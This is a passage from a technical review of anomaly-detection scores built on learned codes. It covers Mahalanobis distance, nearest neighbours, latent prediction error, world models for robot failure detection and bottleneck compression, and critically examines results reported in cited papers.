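Ho and colleagues tried to reduce the instability with shrinkage and PCA. Both methods helped, but they also made normal and anomalous videos harder to tell apart, possibly for the reason illustrated by the two-number example.

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that has the same variance in all $D$ directions:

$$\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{D}\,I .$$

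The trace, $\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma$, is the sum of the variances. At $\rho = 0$ the score is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and at $\rho = 1$ it ranks inputs exactly as Euclidean distance does. In the example, the average variance is 4.52, which is 113 times the variance of the contrast. The anomaly's distance falls from 10 to 2.9 at $\rho = 0.1$ and to 1.3 at $\rho = 0.5$, where about a quarter of normal codes have a larger distance.

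Engineers often set $\rho$ with a formula by Ledoit and Wolf that minimizes the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. That error depends mostly on the large variances, but the anomaly in the example shows up in a direction with small variance.

PCA can make the anomaly even harder to detect. If it keeps only the direction with the most variance, the code contains only the camera's angle, and the anomaly's code is exactly the average.

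Directions with little variance also matter in real codes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) applied PCA to the features of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A few directions held almost all the variance and were enough for classification, but anomalies varied more than normal images even in the directions with very little variance. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) therefore proposes keeping only the directions with the *smallest* variance, on the grounds that product defects are subtle. However, these directions are the hardest to estimate from a small sample, because some of them look constant only for lack of data.

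Shrinkage does not always hurt detection. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that it made little difference to a Mahalanobis detector using features from a pretrained image network. That detector averaged each feature over the whole image, leaving far fewer numbers than a tokenizer's code has, so the covariance estimate may have needed little correction.

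### Combining the distance with reconstruction error

Researchers proposed Mahalanobis distance as a remedy for out-of-bounds reconstruction several years before the robot experiments. A point like (100, 100) in the earlier linear example has no reconstruction error, but its code is many standard deviations from the average. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) therefore adds the two scores:

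$$s(x) = \frac{M(g(x))}{\sigma_M} + \frac{e(x)}{\sigma_e},$$

where $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the two scores on held-out normal data, so that neither dominates.

The experiments used one handwritten digit at a time as normal data and ten bottleneck widths. With the digit 2 as normal data, the AUROCs included these:

| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
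|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

At moderate widths, the distance improved detection that had been getting worse as the code grew. At the greatest width, 798, it made detection worse, and the same happened with each of the digits 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. Each digit had about 5,000 training images, or roughly six per dimension at that width, so a poor covariance estimate is a plausible reason. The combined score could also make detection worse with very narrow codes. For the digit 5 and a code of two numbers, it lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802.

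### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score needs neither an average nor a covariance. It is the average distance from a code to the $k$ closest codes in a stored set of normal data:

$$s_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(z)} \lVert z - z_i\rVert .$$

Nearest-neighbour distance helps when normal codes form clusters. If half the gauge images have an angle near −10 and half near 10, an image with an angle of 0 is at the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is about zero, but its nearest neighbour is about 10 away.

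Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this score depends on how strongly the code represents each feature. Suppose the stored codes all have a contrast of 10, with angles of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The anomaly at (12, 0) is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, while a new normal code at (10, 1) is only 1 away. If the encoder had recorded contrast on a scale ten times smaller, the anomaly would be only 0.2 away, closer than the new normal code. As Balestriero and LeCun's experiments illustrated, a reconstruction loss does not push an encoder to emphasize the features that matter to the user. This may be why the distance to the nearest normal code caught little more than half of the failures in the cable experiment.

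*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a detector for industrial images, combines the two ideas. It estimates one regularized covariance from patches of normal images, uses it to rescale all patch codes so that they vary about equally in every direction, and then searches for neighbours. In the example, the rescaling would restore the influence of contrast, however small its scale.

The choice of score can matter a great deal even when the codes are fixed. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several scores on features from one type of image classifier. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and two similar photograph collections as anomalies, the average AUROCs were:

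| Score on the same features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 |
| Likelihood-based score from a diffusion model of the features | 0.894 |
| Gaussian that ignores correlations | 0.692 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.596 |

Someone who tried only the kernel density estimate, which sums a small bump of probability around each normal code, might have concluded that the features contained almost no signal. The features came from a classifier trained with labels, so the high scores don't show that a tokenizer's codes would work as well.

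Järve and colleagues also prove that ranking inputs by the density of normal codes gives the best possible AUROC if anomalies are spread evenly over the space. But stretching the space can make a dense region sparse, so a density score, too, depends on the coordinates the encoder happens to use.

### Predicting the next code

Latent prediction error uses the order of the frames. A predictor $P$ receives the code of the current frame and estimates the code of the next:

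$$e_t = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert P(z_t) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $k$ is now the number of coordinates in a code. Unlike in reconstruction, the input is not its own target, because the predictor has to estimate a frame that it has not received. In the gauge detector's success model, the predictor learned only from successful inspections. The tokenizer's breadth then becomes an advantage, because it encodes glare faithfully and the predictor has no experience of such codes.

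Prediction can also reveal anomalies that no single code shows. Suppose the camera normally pans so that the angle rises by 1 per frame. After (10, 1), the predictor outputs (10, 2), but the next code is (10, −2). That code is ordinary on its own, with a Mahalanobis distance of 0.7, but the prediction is off by 4.

A predictor can also miss an anomaly. If it has learned to keep the contrast and add 1 to the angle, it correctly predicts that (12, 0) will lead to (12, 1), so glare that lasts for the whole video would cause no error. A predictor that repeats the current frame can also miss lasting anomalies, and training can encourage repetition because consecutive frames differ so little. Ho and colleagues skipped some frames and added a loss term that rewards predictions for being closer to the next frame than to the current one. This discourages repetition, but the training still doesn't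 penalize accurate predictions for anomalies.

Mittag and colleagues compared similar scores in a simulated lunar lander, using 30 normal runs and nine kinds of anomaly. The error of a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action had an average AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.705 for an autoencoder's reconstruction error and 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance probably did poorly because some anomalies changed how the lander responded to its engines while leaving individual states plausible. A shortage of samples is an unlikely explanation, since the lander's state has only eight numbers.

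Prediction had an AUROC of only 0.636 there when the fault affected the main engine alone. It also raised alarms late, on average 272 steps after the anomaly began, out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data.

### Models that expect success

An objection to relying on prediction comes from research on world models, which predict how a scene will develop, often in response to a robot's actions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found that such models tend to predict success even for actions that fail, which the paper calls failure insensitivity.

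In one test, successful action sequences were altered and run in a simulator to see which ones failed. Cosmos Policy, a model that estimates how well a task will go, gave values above 0.5 to about 80% of 484 failing sequences. Its values separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.495, which is no better than chance. Another test, on a real robot arm that moves a cup, compared a different model's predicted images with recordings of a success and a failure. For 65 of 71 failures, the prediction was closer to the success. This measure probably exaggerates the problem, because on a separate set of 15 failing sequences it classed 13 predictions as successful, while a majority of human raters did so for only 8.

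If the training data contain only one action for each situation, $a = \pi(x)$, a model can fit them without learning what a different action would have done. For any predictor $f(x, a)$, the predictor $h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ ignores the action and fits the data equally well. Xu and colleagues note that a trained network may still learn the effects of other actions from related situations.

The objection is strongest against detectors that evaluate a planned action before the robot carries it out. Latent prediction error compares the prediction with what happened, so optimistic predictions can even help. If the model predicts that the cup will stay in the gripper and the cup falls, the observed code differs from the predicted one. But this difference may be brief, because the next input already shows an empty gripper, and the model can predict accurately from there without any information about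 the drop. Predicting further ahead would make the difference last longer.

To fix this, Xu and colleagues fine-tune the model on altered action sequences, including failures. In the simulated test, the share of failures with values above 0.5 fell to 30% and the AUROC rose to 0.743, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 31% to 38%. In a harder set of tasks without such training examples, the AUROC stayed at 0.493. This fine-tuning could harm a detector based on prediction error, because a model that learns to predict a dropped cup will no longer have a high error when a cup is dropped. The gauge detector's failure model is designed to use this effect to recognize known failures.

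*Foresight*, published four months before the objection, partly answers it with a different approach. Zhang and colleagues argue that many robot failures don't look unusual in themselves, because the fault is a mismatch between the intended action and the resulting change. They feed a world model's predicted codes to a separate network trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. The predictions don't have to depict a failure correctly, as long as they differ consistently between the two groups. However, the detector needs examples of failure. Xu and colleagues say that their own repair and detectors of this kind may complement each other.

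### Codes from models that do not reconstruct

Self-supervised models can also improve the codes. They learn from unlabelled data, and many never have to reproduce pixels. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used frozen features from DINOv3, a family of self-supervised image models. They computed the mean and covariance of the features from unlabelled normal images and added a small constant to each variance. They also tried ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and measures how the density changes around each one.

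The table shows the average AUROC over six pairings of small-image collections, the AUROC for the hardest of those pairings, and AUROC for ImageNet photographs of 200 kinds of object against two collections chosen to resemble them.

| Detector | Six pairings | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion reconstruction (DDPM-OOD) | 0.632 | 0.536 | not reported |
| Mahalanobis, small DINOv3 | 0.977 | 0.864 | 0.707 |
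| ReSCOPED, small DINOv3 | 0.975 | 0.864 | 0.614 |
| Mahalanobis, large DINOv3 | 0.991 | 0.970 | 0.887 |
| ReSCOPED, large DINOv3 | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.882 |

With the large model, two very different scores gave almost the same results, so feature quality seems to have mattered more than the choice of score. DINOv3 learned from a broad range of images, as Cosmos did from video, but broad training does less harm here because the mean and covariance still come from normal data alone.

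The gap between 0.632 and 0.991 can't be attributed to self-supervised training alone. The two detectors use different scores as well as different features, DINOv3 was trained on far more data, and Barkley and colleagues took the DDPM-OOD figures from earlier work. They did not apply Mahalanobis distance to codes from a tokenizer, which would have been the most direct comparison.

Zhang and colleagues made a closer comparison for robot video. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict hidden parts of a video as features instead of pixels, and one version also takes the robot's actions into account. Cosmos-Predict2.5 generates video by predicting tokenizer codes. They tested the same three failure detector designs on both sets of codes, using ten simulated tabletop tasks. The detectors reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.89 with the V-JEPA codes and 0.84 to 0.85 with the Cosmos codes. They suggest that detecting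 failures does not require the pixel-level detail that a video generator has to predict.

The comparison was uneven, though, because averaging over positions left 1,408 numbers per frame from V-JEPA but only 16 in total from Cosmos. The averaging could also easily have erased small objects from the Cosmos codes. Cosmos still came close to V-JEPA, which might suggest that tokenizer codes contain a strong failure signal that a detector trained with labels can find.

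But much of that signal could come from which task the robot was doing. The robot succeeded in all 50 attempts to put cream cheese and butter in a basket, but in only 1 of 50 attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. Based on the published success counts, a detector that ranked runs only by their task's failure rate would reach an AUROC of 0.86. The three-way split put runs of every task in both the training and test sets, so a detector trained on either kind of code could have used this shortcut. On the benchmark with the longest runs, half the attempts at each task failed, so the shortcut would give an AUROC of only 0.5. The V-JEPA detector reached 0.76 there, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the Cosmos codes on that benchmark.

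## Compressing the input or the bottleneck

If a model reconstructs anomalies too well, an engineer can limit the information that passes through it by shrinking the input images or narrowing the bottleneck. If the bottleneck discards a scratch, the missing scratch adds to the reconstruction error because the reconstruction is compared with an input that still contains it. But if shrinking the image removes the scratch, it doesn't add to the error, because it is missing from both the input and the reconstruction.

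### Smaller gauge videos

In their main experiment, Ho and colleagues shrank the camera's frames from 1200 × 700 pixels to 512 × 288 before the frozen tokenizer encoded them. In a rerun, they shrank the frames to 256 × 144. They call this 50% more compression, though halving both sides leaves a quarter of the pixels. In a passage about reconstruction error, they write that performance improved.

The table shows how many of the 53 anomalous videos each score caught, first in the main experiment and then in the rerun.

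| Score | Success model alone, 90% | Both models, 90% | Success model alone, 95% | Both models, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 28 → 32 | 26 → 24 | 19 → 21 | 19 → 18 |
| Cosine distance | 24 → 28 | 21 → 13 | 21 → 19 | 19 → 11 |
| Euclidean distance | 40 → 40 | 29 → 35 | 34 → 32 | 20 → 17 |
| Latent prediction error | 50 → 51 | 48 → 50 | 46 → 47 | 41 → 41 |

Reconstruction error detected more anomalies only when the success model was used alone, where the rate rose from 52.8% to 60.4% at the 90% quantile. Under the two-rejection rule, the rate fell from 49.1% to 45.3%. With successes and known failures included, reconstruction error labelled 62 of the 135 test videos correctly in both runs. At the 95% quantile, the total rose from 43 to 46, entirely because the number of correctly labelled known failures rose from 7 to 12. The evidence that the detector improved as a whole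 is therefore weak.

Even the success model's four extra detections could easily be chance. If no other video's result changed, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The success model may also have raised more false alarms in the rerun.

Euclidean distance detected six more anomalies at one quantile (54.7% to 66.0%) but three fewer at the other, so its gain may depend on where the thresholds fell. With 37 calibration videos for the failure model, the 90% threshold depends on about the four highest scores. Cosine distance detected eight fewer anomalies at each quantile, so its loss is less likely to depend on the thresholds.

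The mixed results make sense because shrinking an image affects some faults more than others. If a gauge needle is one pixel wide, halving the image's width and height averages the needle with the dial beside it. This halves the needle's contrast and doubles its share of the image's width, so a misplaced needle adds half as much to the mean squared error as before. Glare may become easier to detect, because a broad patch of it keeps its contrast and its share of the image while random pixel noise loses three quarters of its variance. Blur probably becomes harder to detect, because shrinking removes the fine detail that distinguishes a sharp image from a blurred one. Ho and colleagues do not report separate results for glare, shadow and blur.

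The rerun also did not tighten the tokenizer's bottleneck, because the code used a quarter as many numbers to represent a quarter as many pixels.

In *MedIAnomaly*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of image size and code size separately on seven medical image datasets, using autoencoders trained only on normal images. When they doubled the sides of the images from 64 to 128 pixels and kept the code at 16 numbers, the AUROC fell slightly on all seven, by at most 0.031. When they enlarged the images and widened the code in proportion, to 64 numbers, the AUROC on one set of chest X-rays fell from 0.675 to 0.606. Widening the code alone lowered it to 0.607, so the wider code explains nearly all of that drop. For autoencoders of this kind, code width seems to matter much more than image size.

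### A code with room for normal images only

Cai and colleagues, whose claim about the identity mapping came up earlier, also have an argument for how much a code should carry. It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to identify an image $X$, and the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits that the code $Z$ provides about the image. For normal images $X_n$ and abnormal images $X_a$, an ideal autoencoder satisfies

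$$I(X_n;Z) = H(X_n), \qquad I(X_a;Z) = H(X_n).$$

The left equation means that the code contains everything needed to rebuild a normal image. The right one applies to an abnormal image, which Cai and colleagues treat as a healthy image plus a lesion. The code for this image should describe only the healthy part, so that the decoder returns a healthy image and the lesion appears in the difference between the input and the output. Ordinary training enforces only the left equation, so a code with spare room may also carry the lesion.

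For example, suppose there are eight equally common healthy X-rays, so identifying one takes 3 bits. Each can also have a lesion in one of four places, and identifying the place takes 2 more bits. If the eight healthy X-rays use all eight values of a 3-bit code, the decoder can only produce healthy X-rays, and every lesion will show up as an error. A 5-bit code has 32 values, which leaves 24 that could represent X-rays with lesions.

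The argument is convincing for codes made of bits, but autoencoders use real numbers, and the number of values in such a code doesn't determine how much information it carries. With enough decimal places, a single number could identify any X-ray in a collection. Networks are too smooth to exploit this fully, but the two-number codes that Bouman and Heskes studied could still represent images unlike any training digit.

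Cai and colleagues propose minimizing the entropy of the code whenever it exceeds that of normal data. With an ordinary encoder, this never happens on normal images, because a code calculated from an image cannot have more entropy than the image. It can happen only with abnormal images, which are missing from training. In practice, they limit the width of the code instead.

### When an anomaly is not a normal image plus a lesion

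The right-hand equation also holds only if the healthy image can be recovered from the abnormal one. A dense shadow on a lung hides the tissue behind it, so the encoder can only estimate what that tissue looks like. An inexact estimate matters little for detection, since any plausible healthy lung would still differ from the shadow.

Blur is a more serious exception, because it removes information instead of adding it. Suppose the outline of a sharp gauge image takes 10 bits to describe and the fine detail takes another 20. A blurred image needs only the first 10, so any code with room for the sharp images also has room for the blurred ones. Narrowing the code would damage the sharp images first. An autoencoder with a narrow code also tends to produce blurry copies, which match a blurred input better than a sharp one.

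Other anomalies have no healthy version. In ISIC2018, a collection of skin images, the normal images show ordinary moles and the anomalies show six other kinds of skin lesion. *MedIAnomaly* groups ISIC2018 and Camelyon16, a collection of microscope images of tissue, separately from the five collections in which a lesion changes part of an otherwise healthy image.

### Results by code width

The table gives AUROCs for reconstruction error on all seven collections. Both papers report the same figures for the four they share.

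| Images | 128 numbers | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 0.605 | 0.628 | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.665 |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 0.486 | 0.525 | 0.564 | 0.574 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| Retinas (LAG) | 0.760 | 0.751 | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.833 | 0.684 |
| Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.841 | 0.708 | 0.366 |
| Brain scans (BraTS2021) | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.810 | 0.794 | 0.728 |
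| Skin (ISIC2018) | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.678 | 0.610 |
| Tissue (Camelyon16) | 0.301 | 0.346 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.345 | 0.339 |

Shrinking the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUROC on the RSNA X-rays by 0.124, far more than the variation between training runs. The same change lowered it by 0.157 on the Brain Tumor scans. Cai and colleagues explain this by the greater variety of healthy brain scans, which come from different people and different heights in the head. That is plausible, but they inferred the entropy of both kinds of image from the code size that worked best instead of measuring it, so the same results can't also confirm that the best code size matches the entropy of the data.

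In the Brain Tumor dataset, images with tumours are generally darker, and ranking images by darkness alone gives an AUROC of 0.804. A one-number code can describe little more than an average scan, so bright images may have the largest errors because they have more brightness to reconstruct. That would explain why the AUROC at this width is below 0.5. The scans with and without tumours also come partly from different collections, so a detector could score well by picking up differences unrelated to tumours.

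Pixel brightness is an even stronger baseline for locating tumours in BraTS2021. Marking the brightest pixels gave a pixel average precision of 63.0, while the autoencoder's best score at any width was 36.1.

On the skin images, wide codes did best. *MedIAnomaly* suggests that the other lesions differ so much from moles that even a wide code cannot reproduce them, while the extra width helps it reproduce the moles. We can't test this idea on the tissue images, because anomalies there tended to have lower reconstruction error than normal images at every width.

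### Choosing a width without anomalies

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they used the test results to choose the best width. This gives the narrow autoencoder an advantage in their comparison with more complex methods, which all kept a code of 16 numbers. On the RSNA X-rays, the autoencoder with the best width scored 0.729 and the memory module 0.696, although the memory module did better when both had the same width.

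Averaging over the seven collections gives a rough estimate of how much choosing the code width in hindsight helps. The mean AUROC is 0.654 with 128 numbers everywhere, 0.690 with the default of 16, and 0.714 with the best width for each collection. A moderately narrow code therefore achieves more than half of the possible gain over 128 numbers.

Reconstruction error on held-out normal images is a poor guide to the best bottleneck width, because it often keeps falling as the code grows. In *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025), which used data from particle collisions, the loss fell as the code of a standard autoencoder grew from 4 to 8 to 12 numbers, but detection generally got worse and varied more between training runs. A spiking network, whose units communicate in pulses, handled the wider codes better. According to *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck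 for anomaly detection?* (2022), most papers justify the bottleneck by analogy and never test an autoencoder without one.

The arrangement of the code also affects detection. In *MedIAnomaly*, a code of 16 numbers on a 4 × 4 grid, each describing one part of the image, had an AUROC of 0.551 on the Brain Tumor scans. A code of 16 numbers that each drew on the whole image reached 0.859. The paper suggests that a grid compresses every region equally, even though some regions contain more information than others. Video tokenizers such as Cosmos also use grids, so the size of their codes may be a poor predictor of how they will behave.

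Changing how the detector compares the input and the copy often helped more than changing the width. *MedIAnomaly* also tested perceptual loss, which compares an image classifier's features for the two images. A detector with a 16-number code that used this loss for both training and scoring had an average AUROC of 0.820. It beat the best width for squared error on every collection except the skin images, where its AUROC was only 0.684. The classifier was trained on ImageNet photographs, so this approach adds outside information that a narrower code does not.

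### Low-rank and noisy bottlenecks

Detectors that reconstruct features from a pretrained network can have the same problem. In *ShortcutBreaker*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on normal images of many kinds of product. A frozen vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of features, which the model reconstructs. The model's bottleneck shrinks each list by a factor of four, or by that factor twice for the more varied collections. During training, it also sets some of the numbers to zero at random as it restores the list to full length.

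A bottleneck prevents smooth nonlinear networks, like linear layers, from learning an identity mapping. Suppose the encoder $f$ turns $D$ numbers into $k$, where $k$ is smaller than $D$, and the decoder $g$ restores every input perfectly. Their Jacobians, the matrices that describe how outputs respond to small changes in inputs, must then satisfy $J_g\,J_f = I_D$. This is impossible because $J_g\,J_f$ has rank at most $k$, meaning that it preserves changes in at most $k$ independent directions, while $I_D$ has rank $D$. As with linear layers, the network can still reconstruct some anomalies accurately.

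The experiments used Real-IAD, which has images of 30 kinds of object photographed from five angles. Without a bottleneck, the average anomaly score was 0.024 for normal images and 0.029 for anomalies, which Tang, Hu and colleagues take as a sign of identity mapping. Yet the AUROC was 0.847, so this small difference was fairly consistent. Adding the bottleneck raised the AUROC to 0.887, and it reached 0.908 when they also replaced the decoder's attention layers with a filter that prevents patches from copying themselves.

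It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the low rank. A bottleneck that used only random zeros reached 0.885. The low rank added 0.002 if that test used the ordinary decoder, or 0.017 if it used the new one, with which a single low-rank bottleneck reached 0.902. *ShortcutBreaker* does not specify which decoder the test used, and none of its main comparisons tests a low-rank bottleneck without noise. It also states that one of the earlier noise methods made detection worse, although its table shows an improvement from 0.847 to 0.876.

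### Compression that keeps the shortcut

Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) object in *BoRAD* that compression alone may preserve the shortcut it is meant to remove. A narrow code encourages the network to find the most compact description that is good enough for its training data, and that description may be a general one. Suppose 50 numbers can describe the main edges in any photograph. If they also describe every normal product well enough, training does not push the network to replace them with 50 numbers specific to those products. The code can then still represent a scratch, because a scratch also consists of edges.

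Too much compression causes a different problem when one model handles many products. The codes of different products may overlap, so the decoder reconstructs one product with features of another and the detector raises a false alarm.

Hoang and colleagues therefore try to compress some kinds of variation more than others. During training, their model learns reference vectors called prototypes. One loss reduces the variation around each prototype, where they expect anomalous detail to lie, and another preserves the differences between prototypes. They discard the prototypes after training, so the finished detector compares features with their reconstruction as usual.

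The cosine similarity between original and reconstructed features indicates how closely a model copies its input. In the defective areas of product photographs, it was 0.887 with the full method and 0.903 to 0.914 with three alternatives. In normal areas, it was about 0.951 with the full method. The full method therefore still copies defects quite closely, though less closely than the alternatives do. The whole-image AUROC was 0.982 for the basic model, 0.991 for the full method, and between 0.988 and 0.990 when any one component is removed.

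These results fit the objection but do not prove it, because Hoang and colleagues did not compare their method with one that only narrowed the code. They also warn that the method may be less effective for subtle anomalies close to the normal data.

### When the discarded directions contain the anomaly

The information a code loses is easiest to see in linear compression with PCA. *Ignoring Distractors in the Absence of Labels* (2017) gives an example with three features whose variances are 80, 1 and 0. Dropping the low-variance directions removes the third feature, which is valuable for detecting anomalies because it is constant in normal data.

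Whether this harms a detector depends on which score it uses. Suppose normal data are Gaussian with a variance of 0.01 instead of 0 in the third direction, and an anomaly is shifted by 1, or ten standard deviations, in that direction. The table compares reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance of the compressed code.

| Directions kept | AUROC, reconstruction error | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
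|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Reconstruction error measures what the code leaves out, so it can detect this anomaly when the code discards the third direction. It works best when the code keeps the second direction, because ordinary variation there would otherwise add to the error. Mahalanobis distance is computed from the code itself, so it can detect the anomaly only if the code keeps the third direction. If the engineer applied PCA to the data before training either detector and kept only the first two directions, neither score could detect the anomaly.

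At any of these widths, reconstruction error is no better than chance at detecting an anomaly shifted only in the first direction. Mahalanobis distance can detect it, but only if the shift is large compared with the normal standard deviation of about 9.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* found that low-variance directions held useful signals in the image classifier it examined. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that detection in video games generally improved as a Mahalanobis detector kept more directions, though it declined slightly for two kinds of anomaly in one game. *A Multi-Scale A Contrario method for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2021) favours low-variance directions for finding product defects, because high-variance ones mostly describe overall colour and texture.

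Which direction is most sensitive also depends on the type of change. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) reports that the lowest-variance direction was the most sensitive when only a few measurements changed. But when the variance of one measurement fell, the highest-variance direction could be the most sensitive, provided the correlation between measurements was not too close to 1. Blur reduces variation in this way, so low-variance directions may not be the best for detecting it.

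*Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) selected directions by how well they detected anomalies, in an experiment it calls unrealistic, and found that the best ones followed no pattern of high or low variance. Some of the others harmed detection more than adding pure noise did. An engineer with only normal data can measure each direction's variance, but that may not be enough to decide which directions are safe to discard.

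## Compressing the region that normal codes occupy

A third kind of compression trains the encoder to place normal codes close together, in the hope that the codes of anomalies will stay outside that region. Unlike a narrower bottleneck, it keeps all the numbers in the code. Ascarate and colleagues tested this with variational autoencoders. Their method also gives normal codes a shared direction, which codes in a standard variational autoencoder lack because its penalty pulls the average code to zero.

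### Steering the angles

A length and $n-1$ angles describe a code as completely as its $n$ numbers do. These are its hyperspherical coordinates. The first angle lies between the code and the first axis. To get the second, drop the first number and measure the angle between what remains and the second axis, and so on:

$$\cos\varphi_k = \frac{z_k}{\sqrt{z_k^2 + z_{k+1}^2 + \dots + z_n^2}}.$$

For example, the code (2, 2, 1) has a length of 3. Its first cosine is 2/3, which gives an angle of 48°, and its second is $2/\sqrt{5}$, which gives 27°. In a random Gaussian code of 256 numbers, the first cosine is typically about 1/16 in size, so the angle is within a few degrees of 90°. Most of the other angles are also close to 90°, which is the concentration near the equator described earlier.

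The method replaces the usual Gaussian penalty with one on these angles. For each batch of training images, the loss includes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big[\alpha_k\,(\bar c_k - a_k)^2 + \beta_k\,(s_k - b_k)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar c_k$ is the average of $\cos\varphi_k$ over the batch, $s_k$ is its standard deviation, $a_k$ and $b_k$ are targets, and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are weights. Similar terms control the encoder's spreads and the length of the code, which has a target of $\sqrt{n}$. Setting every $a_k$ to 1 pushes all the angles towards zero and all the codes towards the first axis. An average cosine of 0.06 then costs 0.88 before weighting, and one of 0.5 costs 0.25.

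If every angle reached zero, all codes would be identical and the decoder would return the same image for every input. *Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on generating images, explains that the reconstruction loss counteracts this by spreading the codes out again. Compressing the codes still loses some information. With 128-number codes for handwritten digits, a classifier that used only the nearest codes was 95% accurate for the standard autoencoder and 88% accurate for the compressed one, where the digits overlapped more.

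The cosines between pairs of codes, which Ascárate and colleagues use as a diagnostic, are close to 0 in a standard variational autoencoder and positive after compression. The loss now sets the direction the codes share, so that direction no longer depends on which examples are in the sample, and the loss penalizes the encoder for moving codes elsewhere. This secures the first premise of the argument for cosine distance but not the second, because the loss has no term for the codes of anomalies.

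The group scored each input by its average distance to the three nearest normal codes. Their tables do not include cosine distance to the average code, which did badly on the gauge videos, so we don't know whether it would work on compressed codes.

### Does a smaller volume help?

Ascarate and colleagues compress every angle because this reduces the volume available to normal codes much faster than the alternatives do. On a sphere of radius $R$, the volume of a small region is proportional to

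$$R^{n-1}\prod_{k=1}^{n-2}(\sin\varphi_k)^{\,n-1-k}.$$

For small angles, $\sin\varphi \approx \varphi$. Integrating each angle from 0 to $\varphi_0$ gives a volume proportional to

$$R^{n-1}\,\varphi_0^{(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1} = R^{n-1}\,\varphi_0^{\,n(n-1)/2}.$$

With 20 numbers in the code, shrinking either the radius or only the first angle's limit by 1% leaves 83% of the volume, while shrinking every angle's limit by 1% leaves 15%. With 256 numbers, shrinking the radius or the first angle's limit leaves 8%, while shrinking every angle's limit leaves about $10^{-142}$ of the original volume.

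Reducing the volume that normal codes occupy does not by itself make anomalies easier to detect. In high dimensions, halving the radius of the sphere removes nearly all its volume, but it also halves every distance, including those to anomalies, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Compression helps only if it shrinks the distances between normal codes by a larger factor than the distances from normal codes to anomalies.

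Compressing all the angles shrinks the region most along the code's later numbers. If a code has length 16 and all its angles are below 0.5 radians (29°), its second number is at most 8, its third at most 4, and its eleventh at most 0.016. Only the first few numbers can still vary noticeably, so strongly compressing all the angles acts much like a narrow bottleneck, even though the code keeps its full width.

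The experiments on Mars and galaxy images were less extreme. They compressed the codes toward the direction (1, 1, …, 1). For a code of 256 numbers, the first angle of that direction is 86°, hardly different from that of a random code. Any benefit in these experiments probably comes from gathering the codes around a common direction, wherever on the sphere that direction lies.

### Mars rocks and odd galaxies

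The Mars images come from a rover's camera. Ascarate and colleagues trained on 9,124 typical images and tested on 420 typical and 435 unusual ones, which show things like meteorites, drill holes and broken rocks. The galaxy images come from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies. The anomalies were 924 galaxies that at least 90% of volunteers had called odd, and the test set also included an equal number of ordinary ones. Neither experiment used labels for subgroups of the normal images.

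The table gives the AUROC and the share of anomalies each detector misses when its threshold passes 95% of normal images.

| Detector | Mars, AUROC | Mars, missed | Galaxies, AUROC | Galaxies, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, raw pixels | 0.669 | 63% | 0.740 | 80% |
| Plain autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.617 | 90% | 0.709 | 81% |
| Plain autoencoder, nearest neighbours | 0.681 | 64% | 0.754 | 72% |
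| Standard variational autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.653 | 88% | 0.730 | 80% |
| Standard variational autoencoder, nearest neighbours | 0.664 | 66% | 0.741 | 77% |
| First angle compressed, nearest neighbours | 0.712 | 63% | 0.773 | 82% |
| All angles compressed, nearest neighbours | 0.764 | 62% | 0.789 | 80% |

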